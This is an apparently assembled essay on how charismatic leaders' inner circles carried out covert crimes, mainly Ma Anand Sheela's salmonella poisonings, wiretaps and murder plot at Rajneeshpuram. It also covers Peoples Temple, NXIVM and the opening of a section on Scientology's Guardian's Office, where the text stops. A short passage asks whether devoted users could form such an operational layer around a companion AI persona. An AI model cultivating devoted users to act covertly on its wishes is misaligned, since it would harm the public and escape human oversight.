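# How lieutenants and inner circles turn charismatic leaders' wishes into operations, and whether companion AI could have them

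## What lieutenants do for a charismatic leader

A charismatic leader is a person whose followers obey because they believe in the leader's exceptional gifts, not because law or custom requires it. Founders of new religions are the usual examples, along with some politicians and war leaders. When a movement led by such a person commits a crime, the leader has seldom done the practical work. Suppose a leader tells a few companions over dinner that a local reporter is destroying the community, and members later burgle the reporter's office. The leader may have done none of the work in between. Somebody had to decide that the leader wanted more than sympathy, find out when the office was empty, pay for a car and a motel room, get an identity card in another name, pick two members who would go and keep quiet afterwards, and settle what everyone would tell the police.

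Usually only a few people turn a charismatic leader's wishes into operations. A lieutenant is a follower with delegated authority who directs other followers in the leader's name. The inner circle is the small group of lieutenants who have regular access to the leader or the leader's chief deputy. An operation is a planned action with an aim and with people and resources assigned to it. It is covert if the organiser intends to hide their own part in it.

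Peoples Temple, the American movement that ended in mass death at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978, had a circle of this sort. Gather the People's *Peoples Temple* describes 12 to 20 "angels" who ranked directly below the leader, Jim Jones, and were in charge of money, media and strong-arm tactics. Prosecutors used the phrase "inner circle" in the case against NXIVM, a group of self-improvement businesses that Keith Raniere ran from upstate New York. In the *Superseding Indictment*, it means people who held "special positions of trust and privilege" with Raniere and carried out his directives. That definition assumes the directives were his, which a trial has to prove, while a definition based on access to the leader leaves that question open.

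### Weber on the charismatic staff

The standard account of such circles comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) distinguished three grounds on which people accept commands as legitimate: belief in the legality of rules and the offices they create, belief in the sanctity of tradition, and devotion to the "exceptional sanctity, heroism or exemplary character" of one person. He called the third charismatic authority. His definition depends on whether followers recognise the leader's gifts, not on whether the gifts are real. He was therefore willing to class Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as charismatic while allowing that Smith might have been a deliberate swindler. Walliss, in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, reports a consensus among later commentators that charisma in Weber's sense is a relationship in which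 someone claims special powers and others accept the claim.

Unlike a legal ruler's trained officials, a charismatic leader's staff are, in Weber's description, "not technically trained" and have no salaries, ranks or fixed areas of competence. The leader calls them because he sees charismatic qualities in them, and they live on voluntary gifts, often in common. They have no careers or promotions, and no hierarchy in the strict sense, since the leader steps in when he thinks a disciple is failing at a task. Instead of officeholders, he has agents who use authority he has lent them or have some charisma of their own.

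A disciple's authority has no written limits, so a follower lower down cannot look up whether an order falls within it. A staff picked for devotion may also be bad at the work. *NXIVM Sex Cult Hacked Emails Had Schumer On Enemies List* (Pink) reports testimony from an FBI agent that most of the information NXIVM acquired on its supposed enemies was inaccurate. In exchange, the leader gets commitment. *Gender and charismatic power* (Joosse and Willey, 2020) quotes the sociologist Reinhard Bendix, who thought the commitment of charismatic disciples had "no parallel in the other types of domination".

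Weber offered this as a pure type and said that pure types rarely occur in history. Real inner circles acquire specialists and job titles, and sometimes a whole bureau, such as Scientology's Guardian's Office. Peoples Temple paid for a member, Larry Schacht, to attend medical school and then used him as Jonestown's doctor.

Weber also explained staff loyalty by self-interest. In *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 Munich lecture reprinted in abridged form in the textbook *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology*, he argued that lasting rule requires control of an executive staff and of material goods. He said that material reward and social honour bind the staff to the ruler, and he called the fear of losing them the "final and decisive basis" of this solidarity. He applied this to charismatic leaders too, whose followers get booty, spoils and "premiums of vanity".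 This does not fit easily with the unsalaried disciples of the other text, though a movement that pays no salaries can still give its staff honour.

Letters from Jonestown show both motives at once. *From Jones the Person to Jonestown the Community* (Maaga, 1998) prints one in which Annie Moore, Jones's nurse, told him there was "nothing more I would rather be". In another, she complained that a woman in the settlement had accused her of elitism because Moore was close to Jones and was the sister of Carolyn Layton, one of his chief lieutenants.

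Weber called the group around the leader the "charismatic aristocracy". The term dropped out of most later research until Joosse (2017) revived it in *Max Weber's Disciples*, drawing on ten years of observation of the Canadian spiritual leader John de Ruiter. Joosse argues that leaders are often unsure of their own status in the early stages, and that influential followers not only assist them but also supply material for the emerging persona, with the leader picking up cues from them. If so, part of what a leader "wants" may start with the lieutenants, though one case study cannot show how common this is.

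Harvey (2025), in *Abuse in New Religious Movements*, describes the circle's more ordinary work of keeping up the leader's standing and teaching newcomers how to behave towards him. She does not regard this as abusive in itself, but notes that the circle can become complicit when the leader is abusive. Its members can also be the first to suffer. Eight current and former members of the Buddhist organisation Rigpa said that its leader, Sogyal Rinpoche, beat senior students. An investigator commissioned by Rigpa concluded that Sogyal had abused some of his inner circle, and that senior teachers knew of some of the abuse and did not address it.

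### The six tasks

The people and routines that turn a leader's wish into an act may be called an operational layer. They do six tasks, and Peoples Temple and NXIVM provide an example of each.

- Interpreting means deciding what the leader wants and telling others. The woman who accused Annie Moore of elitism also said that she "just used Dad's name" to get out of work, "Dad" being Jones.
- Planning means turning an aim into steps. The diarist Edith Roller described at least one rehearsal of mass suicide at Jonestown before she died there, as Rebecca Moore (2022), in *Peoples Temple and Jonestown in the Twenty-First Century*, relates.
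- Supplying covers money, equipment and papers. Gothamist's *Seagram's Heiress Clare Bronfman, 3 Others Arrested In Nxivm 'Sex Cult' Case* reports an allegation that NXIVM's bookkeeper gave a foreigner whom the United States had refused entry an identity card with a dead woman's surname and birthday.
- Assigning means choosing who does what. The attack on Congressman Leo Ryan's party, at an airstrip six miles from Jonestown, was the job of a group of gunmen and not of the settlement at large.
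- Concealing keeps outsiders, and sometimes members, from learning what happened. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, NXIVM's lawyers handed over altered videotapes in a lawsuit with the false claim that they were unedited.
- Enforcing keeps followers obedient and quiet. Peoples Temple made people who broke its rules box against a stronger loyalist.

One person may do several of these tasks, and most of them look harmless on their own. For example, a bookkeeper can book travel without knowing what the trip is for.

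Lieutenants often conceal things from the group's own members. Weber held that a charismatic leader has to keep proving their gift, and is likely to lose authority if the proof fails for long. Lieutenants can fake this proof, as Carolyn Layton and others did in California in the early 1970s when they helped Jones stage miraculous healings. According to Maaga, they reasoned that people might come for the miracles but would stay for the social justice. The staging also created a bond that Weber's account leaves out, since Jones and his staff could now expose each other. Walliss lists the exposure of trickery, loss of reputation and loss of health among the crises that have preceded violence in such groups.

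### Degrees of authorisation

A leader can be involved in an act to very different degrees. The burglary of the reporter's office, for example, could happen in five ways.

| Degree of authorisation | What passes between leader and lieutenant | What the lieutenant can truthfully tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit order | The leader says to break into the office | "He told us to do it" |
| Approval of a proposal | The lieutenant brings a plan and the leader agrees | "He agreed to it" |
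| Hint | The leader says that the reporter must be stopped, and leaves the means open | "He wants her stopped" |
| Silence | The leader learns of the plan and does not object | "He knows about it" |
| No knowledge | Nothing | Nothing about the leader |

In all five cases, the two members who break in may hear "he told us to do it." They can seldom check whether he did, and they cannot check at all when one lieutenant is the sole channel, meaning the only person who tells others what the leader wants. Ma Anand Sheela came close to that position at Rajneeshpuram, the Oregon commune of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh.

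Historians have trouble placing even famous events on this scale. Moore writes that the gunmen at the airstrip, who killed Ryan, three journalists and a defecting member, acted on Jones's command, which is an explicit order. But she writes that a Temple member in Guyana's capital, more than 125 miles away, then killed her three children and herself under orders that came by shortwave radio "from Jonestown", which leaves open who gave them.

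Maaga goes much further, arguing that Jones had shared authority with his leadership circle but that after the move to Guyana the circle, and specifically the women in it, held it alone, "perhaps including the authority to carry out the suicides". She writes that "In Guyana Jones was managed by his church." One reason she gives is that the settlement ran on agriculture, carpentry and health care, which Jones knew little about, so department heads worked in relative freedom. The other is that Jones was failing. His autopsy found a tranquilliser at levels generally accepted as lethal in his liver and kidneys but below that range in his brain, which Maaga takes as a sign of long use. Witnesses described slurred speech, and eleven days before the deaths he could not walk without help.

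This is good evidence that others ran Jonestown from day to day, but much weaker evidence about the killings. Freedom to manage livestock does not imply authority over nine hundred lives, and Jones could still give orders while he was sick. One resident recalled that from August 1978 he held meetings every night and spoke to residents by loudspeaker from his house. Maaga qualifies her claim with "perhaps", which seems about right. Still, her argument is a useful check on the habit of tracing everything to one man. Harvey cites the sociologist James Richardson, who calls that habit the "myth of the omnipotent leader" and pairs it with the myth of the passive, brainwashed follower.

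### Why "who ordered it?" is hard to settle

Leaders give sensitive instructions in private. The FBI holds hundreds of recordings of meetings at Jonestown, but they feature reports on livestock and crops. When two people talk in a cabin, the only record is what each of them later says, and most of the people at Jonestown who could have described such a conversation died. Some leaders also make sure they can plausibly deny having ordered or known of an act.

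The people who do talk afterwards have something to gain. In American federal courts, a defendant who gives prosecutors useful evidence against someone else can hope for a shorter sentence, so a lieutenant who pleads guilty has a reason to shift blame to the leader. The news report *Raniere stands alone* records that all of Raniere's co-defendants in the NXIVM case pleaded guilty before his trial. Raniere was sentenced to 120 years. Clare Bronfman, an heiress who sat on NXIVM's executive board, was sentenced to 81 months for immigration and identity offences and forfeited $6 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020, *NXIVM Executive Board Member Clare Bronfman Sentenced to 81 Months in Prison*).

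However, a lieutenant may plead guilty without agreeing to cooperate with prosecutors. NXIVM's president, Nancy Salzman, admitted hacking into email accounts, and her plea included no cooperation agreement, according to the Albany Times-Union report that Ortega (2019) quotes. Because an admission like hers exposed her to prison and did not commit her to testify against anyone, it deserves more weight than an accusation that shortens the accuser's sentence.

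Leaders have the opposite incentive. In Pink's account of the closing arguments, Raniere's lawyer told the jury that NXIVM's members were independent people making "adult choices". This defence is hard to rebut because it may be partly true if the leader gave only a hint.

Documents would help, but the people with most to hide often keep the files and can destroy or doctor them. Moore argues that surviving cables, letters and audiotapes from the time are frequently more accurate than what people recall forty years later, and she values Roller's diaries because Roller wrote them without knowing how events would end. Moore has a personal stake, which she discloses, because Carolyn Layton and Annie Moore were her sisters. Records from the time can also mislead. The first Guyanese official to reach the bodies reported four hundred dead because someone had told him of four hundred passports, but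 the true figure was more than double that.

Scholars also disagree about how far to trust former members as witnesses. Harvey describes a long split between researchers in "cultic studies", who gave priority to ex-members' testimony, and sociologists of new religions, who suspected that those who spoke out were the ones with grievances. She thinks her own side, the sociologists, gave too much weight to insiders' accounts. She recommends comparing as many kinds of witness as possible, but this works less well for a covert operation that only a few people ever knew about.

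### Companion AI, personas and instances

A companion AI is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. It runs on a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. The named character that the model plays with a user over many conversations is a persona. Each running copy of the model, or each conversation, is an instance, and by default instances don't share information, so two people who talk to "the same" companion are talking to separate instances. Devoted users are those attached strongly enough to a persona to make real sacrifices or take real risks for it. Lieutenants act on what they think the leader wants, so whether the software actually wants anything is a separate question. But lieutenants normally know one another and meet the leader in person, while a companion's users are mostly strangers who each talk to it alone on a screen. Does a companion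 AI therefore have no operational layer, or could a few devoted users come to supply one?

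## Ma Anand Sheela and the inner circle at Rajneeshpuram

Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh was an Indian mystic who attracted a large Western following at Poona, India, in the 1970s. In 1981 he moved to the United States. That July his followers, known as sannyasins, bought a 64,000-acre cattle ranch in central Oregon, and he joined them in August. They built a commune there and called it Rajneeshpuram. *United States v. Croft* (Canby, 1997), an appeal court's opinion in the case of two of the commune's leaders, puts the commune's eventual population at about 4,000, with 10,000 to 15,000 people at the annual celebrations.

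By the time the commune collapsed in late 1985, a small group of its managers had poisoned hundreds of people in a nearby town, set fire to a county office, tapped the commune's telephones and planned to murder a federal prosecutor. Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, organised these crimes. Rajneesh blamed her and her associates. She has denied the crimes, and at least once she said that he gave the order.

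### The secretary of a silent guru

Rajneesh did not speak in public for most of his time in Oregon. Sherwood (2022), in *Guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh Is Indicted for Immigration Fraud*, describes him as silent from 1981 to 1985, touring the town in one of his Rolls-Royces while Sheela and a tight circle of mostly female devotees governed. Willamette Week's *The Red Menace* dates the vow of silence to 1983, which is probably too late. Ava Avalos, a sannyasin who later became a prosecution witness, recalled that he had already stopped speaking in public when she visited in the summer of 1982. Her 1995 testimony, reproduced in Epstein Exposed's *Criminal trial testimony* (2011), is the fullest insider account of how the circle worked.

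Rajneesh still talked in private, mostly to Sheela. According to Avalos, she saw him every evening to go through the commune's business and ask what he wanted done. The Oregon History Project's *Ma Anand Sheela (b. 1950)* (2002) calls her the only person who regularly conversed with him. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported Rajneesh as saying that during his silence only Sheela, his physician, his dentist and his caretaker had access to him. The thousands of others, and most of the managers, had to rely on Sheela to tell them what he wanted.

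Avalos testified that when Sheela was away, one of two other women, Savita or Vidya, went to see Rajneesh in her place. This must have happened fairly often, since Sheela spent most of March and April 1985 in Australia, according to The New Republic's *Bhagwan’s Final Year*. Avalos said that Sheela was always afraid Rajneesh would tell one of the other two something and not her, and that she insisted the three share whatever he told them so that he could not play them off against each other. Sheela evidently understood that her position depended on nobody else having independent access to him.

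The circle also handled the letters that disciples around the world wrote to Rajneesh asking for spiritual advice. For some months, Avalos worked in the typing pool that answered them. The typists read each letter, wrote a few lines, and added a quotation from books that sorted Rajneesh's sayings by subject, such as love or death. Sheela then signed for him. Writing to Rajneesh would therefore not have let a disciple bypass the staff.

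Sheela controlled access to Rajneesh, which gave her several kinds of power. She could send people away from the ranch, which for a devotee meant losing him. Avalos said that by 1985 she could not imagine living anywhere else. Devotees' attachment to Rajneesh also made praise valuable. After a bomb exploded at the group's Portland hotel in July 1983, Avalos, who managed the hotel, received a watch from Rajneesh and a message that he was proud of her, and she felt deeply honoured. Members also got used to seeking approval from the women around Sheela. At the 1995 trial, the prosecutor reminded the jury that when a lawyer asked Richard Langford, a weapons expert in the security force, what he did on his own initiative, he had answered, "I run everything past the moms."

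Cult Education Institute's *Thwarted Rajneeshee leaders attack enemies, neighbors with poison*, a repost of part of a 2011 newspaper investigation, argues that much of Sheela's standing came from her promise to build a utopia on the ranch, and that Rajneesh pressed her relentlessly to remove any obstacles to it. County planners, state lawyers and immigration officials therefore threatened her own position as well as the commune.

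### Who did what

The people who carried out the covert operations already ran the commune's departments. The department heads, called coordinators, met each week at Sheela's house to exchange information and hear what she wanted, then passed this on to their staff. The table lists the main members' ordinary posts and their parts in the covert work. The right-hand column draws on verdicts, guilty pleas, newspaper investigations and the testimony of other members.

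| Member | Ordinary post | Part in covert operations |
|---|---|---|
| Savita (Sally-Anne Croft) | Second-in-command, head of finance | Money for the plot against Turner |
| Vidya (Ann McCarthy) | President of the commune, head of personnel and legal work | Went to look at Turner's house, according to Avalos |
| Su (Susan Hagan) | Head of construction, heavy equipment and security | Led a planning meeting and joined the team that was to kill Turner |
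| Puja (Diane Onang) | Nurse in charge of the medical department | Ran a hidden laboratory and supplied poison |
| Krishna Deva (David Knapp) | Mayor and public spokesman | Took part in an early poisoning attempt |
| Shanti Bhadra (Jane Stork) | Treasurer of the religious foundation | Bought handguns and stabbed Rajneesh's doctor |
| Anugiten (Richard Langford) | Weapons expert | Joined the same team and looked after its guns |
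| Yogini (Alma Peralta) | Sheela's aide | Took part in poisoning attempts and joined the same team |
| Ava Avalos | Hotel manager, later Savita's assistant | Poisonings, arson and surveillance |

Puja was probably the closest to Sheela. The two had been friends since India, and Puja gave Sheela medication for stress every day. Her official post let her order troublesome sannyasins into isolation on false diagnoses and overrule the commune's own doctors. The clinic was a place to hold people as well as a cover for the laboratory.

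The 1983 hotel bombing gave Sheela a reason to sort members by reliability. She doubled the security force and listed 24 people she thought strong enough to protect Rajneesh with their lives. Avalos, then about 23, was surprised to be included, since most of the others were the ranch's leading figures. They trained with pistols, rifles and Uzi submachine guns and took two-hour shifts at all hours of the night in a guard tower behind Rajneesh's house. They also had departments to run and could not keep up, so the list grew to 38. Avalos said that by the summer of 1985 she was sleeping four or five hours a night at most. Guarding Rajneesh was legal, but it left a group of members armed, tired and used to secret assignments, and several of them later joined the plot against Turner.

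The 2011 investigation compares Sheela to a spy master. Her operatives worked alone or in small teams and often did not know about one another's assignments. On one of Avalos's trips to poison restaurants, the driver did not know what she was doing. This secrecy limited what any one person could reveal. Sheela dropped the precaution in 1985, when she discussed murder in front of a roomful of people.

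### The plan to win Wasco County

The commune lay mostly in Wasco County. By late 1983 the county government was refusing building permits that the commune needed to grow, and Oregon's attorney general had sued to dissolve the city that the sannyasins had incorporated on the ranch. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* describes the subsequent decision to take control of the county's governing board in the November 1984 election. HeraldNet's *Bioterror attack haunts town* says the targets were two of the three seats on the board and the sheriff's office.

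Sheela had already done something similar in Antelope, a nearby town with fewer than 50 residents. In April 1982 she told about 60 sannyasins to move there, and they won control of the town council that November. The group had enough members to take over Antelope but not Wasco County.

It is unclear how much of the idea came from Rajneesh. Cult Education Institute's *Rajneeshee leaders take revenge on The Dalles with poison, homeless*, another part of the 2011 series, says he pushed for more extreme acts than poisoning officials. As support, it reports that Sheela told her inner circle he was fed up with the county and wanted his people to win a seat on the board, or control of it. That is evidence only of what Sheela told people. Even if she reported him accurately, wanting seats on a county board is legal, and she did not say there that he had approved any particular way of getting them.

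The plan needed a candidate, more friendly votes and fewer hostile ones. One sannyasin hid her connection with the ranch and moved to The Dalles, the county seat, intending to run for office.

For the second, Sheela created a programme called Share-A-Home. Members chartered buses with her American Express card and sent them to cities across the country to collect homeless people, mostly men, with promises of food, beer and rest. The leaders described this as charity, but new arrivals had to register to vote. A 1994 chronology in The Oregonian counted more than 3,000 arrivals, while Willamette Week gives 4,300. *Rajneeshees’ Oregon dream ended in disgrace* (John, 2023) puts the cost of bringing them in at $1 million.

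The third part relied on Puja's laboratory. During the summer of 1984, members of the secret teams, including the mayor, Krishna Deva, tried to make people in The Dalles ill. These attempts produced no public reports of sickness, and Sheela pressed Puja for something stronger. In late August, three county commissioners toured the ranch, and Puja poisoned two of them, William Hulse and Ray Matthew, with salmonella. Hulse spent four days in hospital, where doctors told him he would have died without treatment. Matthew was ill for two days, alone in a mountain cabin. The exact date of the visit is uncertain. The Oregonian's chronology gives 24 August, but it also lists four poisoned restaurants in The Dalles when there were ten.

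When Hulse publicly accused the commune, one of its public relations staff wrote to him that he was making "a hysterical accusation". The writer may have believed this, because only a handful of people knew what had happened. Keeping operations secret from one's own side has the advantage that the people who issue denials can be sincere.

In September the group contaminated food in ten restaurants in The Dalles, and 751 people fell ill. Hospitals admitted 45 of them, and nobody died, according to figures that Food Safety News' *Former guru follower decries bio-terror guilt in new Netflix documentary* credits to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The victims included a state trooper, a furniture dealer and their small children. Later confessions described the contamination as a test for a larger attack meant to keep people at home on election day. The timing supports this,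 because most people who caught food poisoning in September would have recovered by the November vote.

Some residents suspected the commune from the start but had no proof. A state health official blamed the outbreak on poor hygiene among workers at all the restaurants at once. When Oregon congressman Jim Weaver accused the commune in a speech in early 1985, the Associated Press called the speech "rambling and incoherent". Krishna Deva replied that fifteen Oregonians would die for every sannyasin killed in an attack on the sect. The poisoning remained officially unsolved until the commune collapsed.

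The election plan had already failed by then because of the buses. Many of the new arrivals had serious mental illnesses, and fights broke out. Staff secretly drugged them with the tranquilliser Haldol, and Avalos later admitted knowing about it. People listening to the ranch's bugged pay phones heard one man, Felton Walker, apparently planning to kidnap Rajneesh. Members took him to the clinic on the pretext of a tuberculosis test, drugged him, and questioned him for hours with much of the inner circle present, including Sheela and at least six others. They learned little, kept him sedated for two more days and then threw him off the ranch.

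The commune also could not hide its effort to register thousands of strangers to vote. Watchdog groups called for a fraud investigation, and Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, monitored whether the new voters met the residency rules. According to the Oregon Encyclopedia, the effort "fell far short of influencing county elections". In October the commune began putting homeless people out, at first giving them bus tickets home and later leaving them on the streets of Portland, The Dalles and smaller towns. Sheela tried to use the crisis to bargain with Governor Vic Atiyeh, whose National Guard commanders had told him they could mobilise 10,000 soldiers. Atiyeh let his staff meet her, but the talks failed.

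The circle was good at secret jobs that needed a few devoted people, but winning an election took thousands of votes. The homeless recruits had no loyalty to Rajneesh and no reason to keep Sheela's secrets. She also never carried out the larger poisoning.

### Wiretaps and the plot against Charles Turner

Sheela began bugging the ranch in January 1984 because she feared police agents and dissident members. The Oregonian put the cost at $100,000 a month and more than $1 million in all. Staff monitored at least 36 telephones around the clock, including the visitors' pay phones, and hid microphones in cabins, workplaces, hotel rooms and a restaurant table. In *25 years after Rajneeshee commune collapsed, truth spills out*, the first part of the 2011 series, Zaitz calls the bugging the largest illegal wiretapping operation ever uncovered. Twenty-five people had pleaded guilty to a wiretapping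 charge or been indicted on one by the end of 1985.

The microphones gave Sheela more power as the sole channel between Rajneesh and the members. She could learn what members said to one another, including any doubts about the orders she passed on, while they could not find out what Rajneesh had said to her.

In January 1985 members of the group burgled the county courthouse and set fire to the planning office. Cult Education Institute's *Rajneeshee leaders see enemies everywhere as questions compound* describes how they threw away their clothes on the drive back to a safe house and made a prearranged call to a ranch leader to report success. The planners were back at work within two weeks, and a few months later the same circle began planning murder.

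Charles Turner was the US Attorney for Oregon, the state's chief federal prosecutor. His office was investigating sham marriages between American and foreign sannyasins, and the group feared that fraud findings would lead to Rajneesh's deportation. In May 1985, a jury awarded $1.7 million to Helen Byron, a former member who had sued to recover money she said she had lent the commune. In a Portland hotel room after the verdict, Sheela told Avalos and Yogini that the commune would never get a fair trial in Oregon and would have to take the law into its own hands.

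A day or two later she repeated this to a group in her bedroom at the ranch and told them they would have to kill some of the commune's enemies, Turner among them. Su then took over the meeting, Canby records, "so that everyone knows that Sheela isn't forcing us to this". Everyone was to take responsibility for their own part, which made it harder for anyone to say later that they had only followed orders.

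Avalos named four people who objected at a later meeting, when Su asked who was in and who was out. One said she supported Sheela but could not kill anybody. Sheela asked two of the objectors to leave the room. None of the four seems to have warned the police at the time.

The group divided the work into parts, and Sheela had the final say over who did each.

- For money, Sheela said Savita would provide it. Canby gives its purpose as guns and passports. Members of the team were also to have cash and an open plane ticket in case they had to flee.
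- For weapons, Shanti Bhadra and Rikta (Phyllis Caldwell) travelled to Texas and New Mexico and bought handguns, because the ranch had registered its own guns legally and police could have traced them. Anugiten took charge of the new ones.
- For false identification, Shanti Bhadra obtained a New York card in another name. Avalos posed as a woman whose wallet she had stolen, and signed for a car under an invented name.
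- For surveillance, Avalos and a sannyasin called Samadhi (Carol Matthews) searched for Turner's home from a rented apartment in Portland, where they changed out of their red clothes. The only picture of him they had came from an old college yearbook, so Krishna Deva borrowed a miniature camera to photograph him at a social event.

During one of these trips, Samadhi told Avalos that the purpose of killing Turner was to interrupt the immigration inquiry and give the commune more time. Vidya asked to come along after a press conference on 21 June. This astonished Avalos, since the top leaders never went on such errands, and she worried that somebody would catch Vidya, the commune's president, driving around a prosecutor's neighbourhood.

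Nobody tried to kill Turner, according to Canby's court opinion. Willamette Week reports that he fell ill after drinking coffee he had left unattended, but the court opinion is the better source. One of the plotters threw the guns into a lake on the ranch. Investigators later suspected that Sheela had been too busy with rivals inside the commune to carry out the plot.

Those rivals threatened her access to Rajneesh. A group of wealthy disciples had gained his favour, and one of them, Hasya, was married to his physician, Devaraj. According to The Oregonian, Sheela feared that Devaraj would use his access to have Hasya replace her as secretary. On 6 July 1985, during a festival, Shanti Bhadra stabbed Devaraj with a poisoned syringe. He nearly died and spent ten days in hospital. Rajneesh later said that Sheela's group had tried to poison the three other people who had been able to see him during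 his silence. Avalos's testimony supports his claim about two of them. She admitted taking part in poisoning Devaraj numerous times and in several attempts on Vivek, Rajneesh's longtime companion and presumably the caretaker he counted among the three.

The same month, Rajneesh began speaking to his followers again and taking back control. Sheela now had far less to offer, because anybody at the ranch could hear what he thought. She told her closest associates that she was no longer willing to go to prison or give up her life for him. In mid-September she resigned by letter and flew to Europe, and others followed. Avalos went with them as far as a Portland hotel. She woke to hear that they were planning to buy a disco in Europe, decided that the idea was absurd and that everything she had done was wrong, and went back to the ranch.

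### What Rajneesh knew

Within days of Sheela's departure, Rajneesh publicly accused her and her companions of arson, wiretapping, attempted murder and mass poisoning, and invited the authorities in. FBI agents and state police soon set up offices at the ranch and found the microphones and the laboratories. Rajneesh said the group might even have killed him, since his silence had suited them and they would have gained still more if he were gone.

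Rajneesh invited the FBI onto a ranch full of evidence, which one wouldn't expect a guilty man to do. But he knew he was under investigation for immigration fraud, and the worst of the evidence pointed to Sheela. His list of crimes was also very detailed for someone who had supposedly just learned of them. He may have heard the details from members who stayed behind, or he may have already known many of them. Avalos, who had taken part in many of the crimes, said that some of the accusations circulating at the ranch were true and some were not.

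Sheela's statements are no more reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Top Disciple Calls Guru a Liar* describes her first reply, an interview with the German magazine Stern. In it she denied every crime Rajneesh had accused her of and said she had tried to warn him that the commune was running out of money. She later claimed that he had ordered the bugging, saw enemies everywhere, and was often intoxicated with Valium and laughing gas. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier denial, because it implies that the bugging took place. Two decades after the poisonings, she told Willamette Week that she had been a scapegoat but did not blame Rajneesh. In a 2021 documentary, she was still denying the salmonella attack.

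Courts convicted Sheela of attempted murder, illegal wiretapping and the salmonella poisonings, among other crimes. Published figures for her time in prison range from 29 to 39 months. West German police arrested her on 28 October 1985, and the Oregon History Project dates her release to 13 December 1988, so she could have spent at most 37 and a half months in custody. The 39-month figure is therefore wrong, and the 29-month figure, which The Oregonian and Willamette Week both give, probably leaves out the time before her sentence.

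Rajneesh admitted much less. In November 1985 he pleaded guilty to two immigration felonies, paid $400,000 and left the country. At a hearing after his arrest, a federal prosecutor told the magistrate that he could not link Rajneesh to the murder attempts, but that reports showed his followers would act on his behalf, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Assassination Plots on Guru’s Behalf Alleged*. Rajneesh died in January 1990, and a grand jury did not indict anyone for the Turner conspiracy until that May, so no court tested whether he knew of it.

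The most direct evidence against Rajneesh is a tape. Avalos testified that after the members objected to killing, Sheela asked Rajneesh about it, recorded his answer and played it for them. The sound was hard to make out, and a member called Param Bodhi transcribed it. As Avalos remembered it, Rajneesh said that it would be necessary to kill people to stay in Oregon, that killing people was not such a bad thing, and that Hitler was a great man, though he could not say so publicly. Members later called the recording the "Hitler tape".

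If Avalos remembered correctly, the tape is much stronger evidence than Sheela's word alone, because the group recognized Rajneesh's voice. But Sheela had chosen the question, made the recording and decided what to play. Rajneesh's remark that killing was necessary could have been a reply to a proposal to shoot named officials, or to something much vaguer. Avalos did not say that the tape mentioned Turner. At the first meetings Sheela had appealed to the commune's survival, and she went to get Rajneesh's words only when people she trusted refused to take part, apparently because she thought he could persuade them.

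Krishna Deva, the mayor, is a weaker witness on this point than his rank suggests. According to Morris (1985), a police sergeant's log, he agreed in October 1985 to testify against Sheela and others, and he directed investigators to a particular box of tapes that might bear on the crimes. When he pleaded guilty to racketeering and immigration conspiracy, he gave the attorney general a detailed statement on how Rajneesh and Sheela together controlled the ranch. But neither Rajneesh nor Avalos names him among the people who regularly saw Rajneesh in private, so much of what he knew about Rajneesh's wishes must have come from Sheela.

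| Evidence about Rajneesh | How it reached the witnesses | What it would show, if true |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted seats on the county board | Only through Sheela | A wish, with the means left open |
| He ordered the wiretapping | Only through Sheela | An explicit order |
| He said killing would be necessary | His recorded voice, but only on a tape that Sheela made and played | Approval of killing in general |
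| He and Sheela controlled the ranch together | Krishna Deva, probably in large part through Sheela | Authority over the commune, but not knowledge of a given crime |
| He knew of the crimes in September 1985 | His own public speech | Knowledge after the event, and possibly before |
| He committed immigration fraud | His own guilty plea | Direct involvement |

Avalos may not be a fully reliable witness. She received complete immunity, and all five prosecution witnesses at the 1995 trial of Savita and Su had made deals. Several of the deals let the government alone decide whether a witness had broken them. The trial judge condemned that clause and refused to enforce it where it covered the truth of testimony. Three of the witnesses, including Avalos, said a man was at a planning meeting when his passport showed he was abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *2 From Oregon Commune Convicted in Murder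 Plot* (1995) reports that the defence called one witness, a former commune leader who contradicted the prosecution's account. Shanti Bhadra, by then in Germany, denied that either defendant had been at the meeting where the plot began, but she would not come to testify without broad immunity. The jury deliberated for four days, deadlocked over one defendant for part of that time, and convicted both, who each received five years.

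There are also good reasons to believe Avalos. She tried to confess to the FBI before she had any deal, but the agent refused to hear her until she had a lawyer. An FBI agent confirmed that she had rented an apartment and a car under false names, and she led investigators to Turner's house. This evidence supports her account of the surveillance but doesn't show what was on the tape.

Rajneesh probably did want the commune's opponents out of the way, and he may well have said that violence was acceptable. That amounts to a hint or general approval on the scale of authorisation. The evidence that he knew in advance about the restaurants or about Turner in particular is thin, and nearly all of it came through Sheela. The attacks on his own household also count against the idea that he directed everything. It is hard to see why he would have wanted his physician dead, and Sheela had an obvious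 motive. Yet Avalos, who helped to poison the physician, testified that everything she did until the day she left was for Rajneesh and the commune.

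## Scientology's Guardian's Office

At Rajneeshpuram, Sheela passed on the guru's wishes mostly by word of mouth, so courts later had to rely on the memories of people who had made deals with prosecutors. Officials in the Church of Scientology's Guardian's Office put their covert orders to infiltrate government agencies in writing, initialled them, reported back when they had carried them out, and filed the copies. In July 1977, FBI agents searched two of the office's buildings in Los Angeles and seized the files.

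The American writer L. Ron Hubbard founded Scientology in the early 1950s and set up the Guardian's Office in 1966 to protect it. Between 1974 and 1976 its officials placed agents in American and Canadian government agencies and copied thousands of confidential documents. They also gathered intelligence on private critics such as the journalist Paulette Cooper. The American thefts are usually called Operation Snow White, after a programme name on some of the orders.

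The fullest account is the *Stipulation of Evidence* that prosecutors and nine defendants agreed to in 1979 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. It draws on the files from Los Angeles, a handwriting expert, and the testimony of Michael Meisner, who ran the office's covert work in Washington before he began cooperating with the government. Meisner had reasons to please prosecutors, as Avalos did in Oregon, but for many of the events he described, there is also a letter from the same week with his superiors' initials on it.

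### Bureaus, ranks and routing marks

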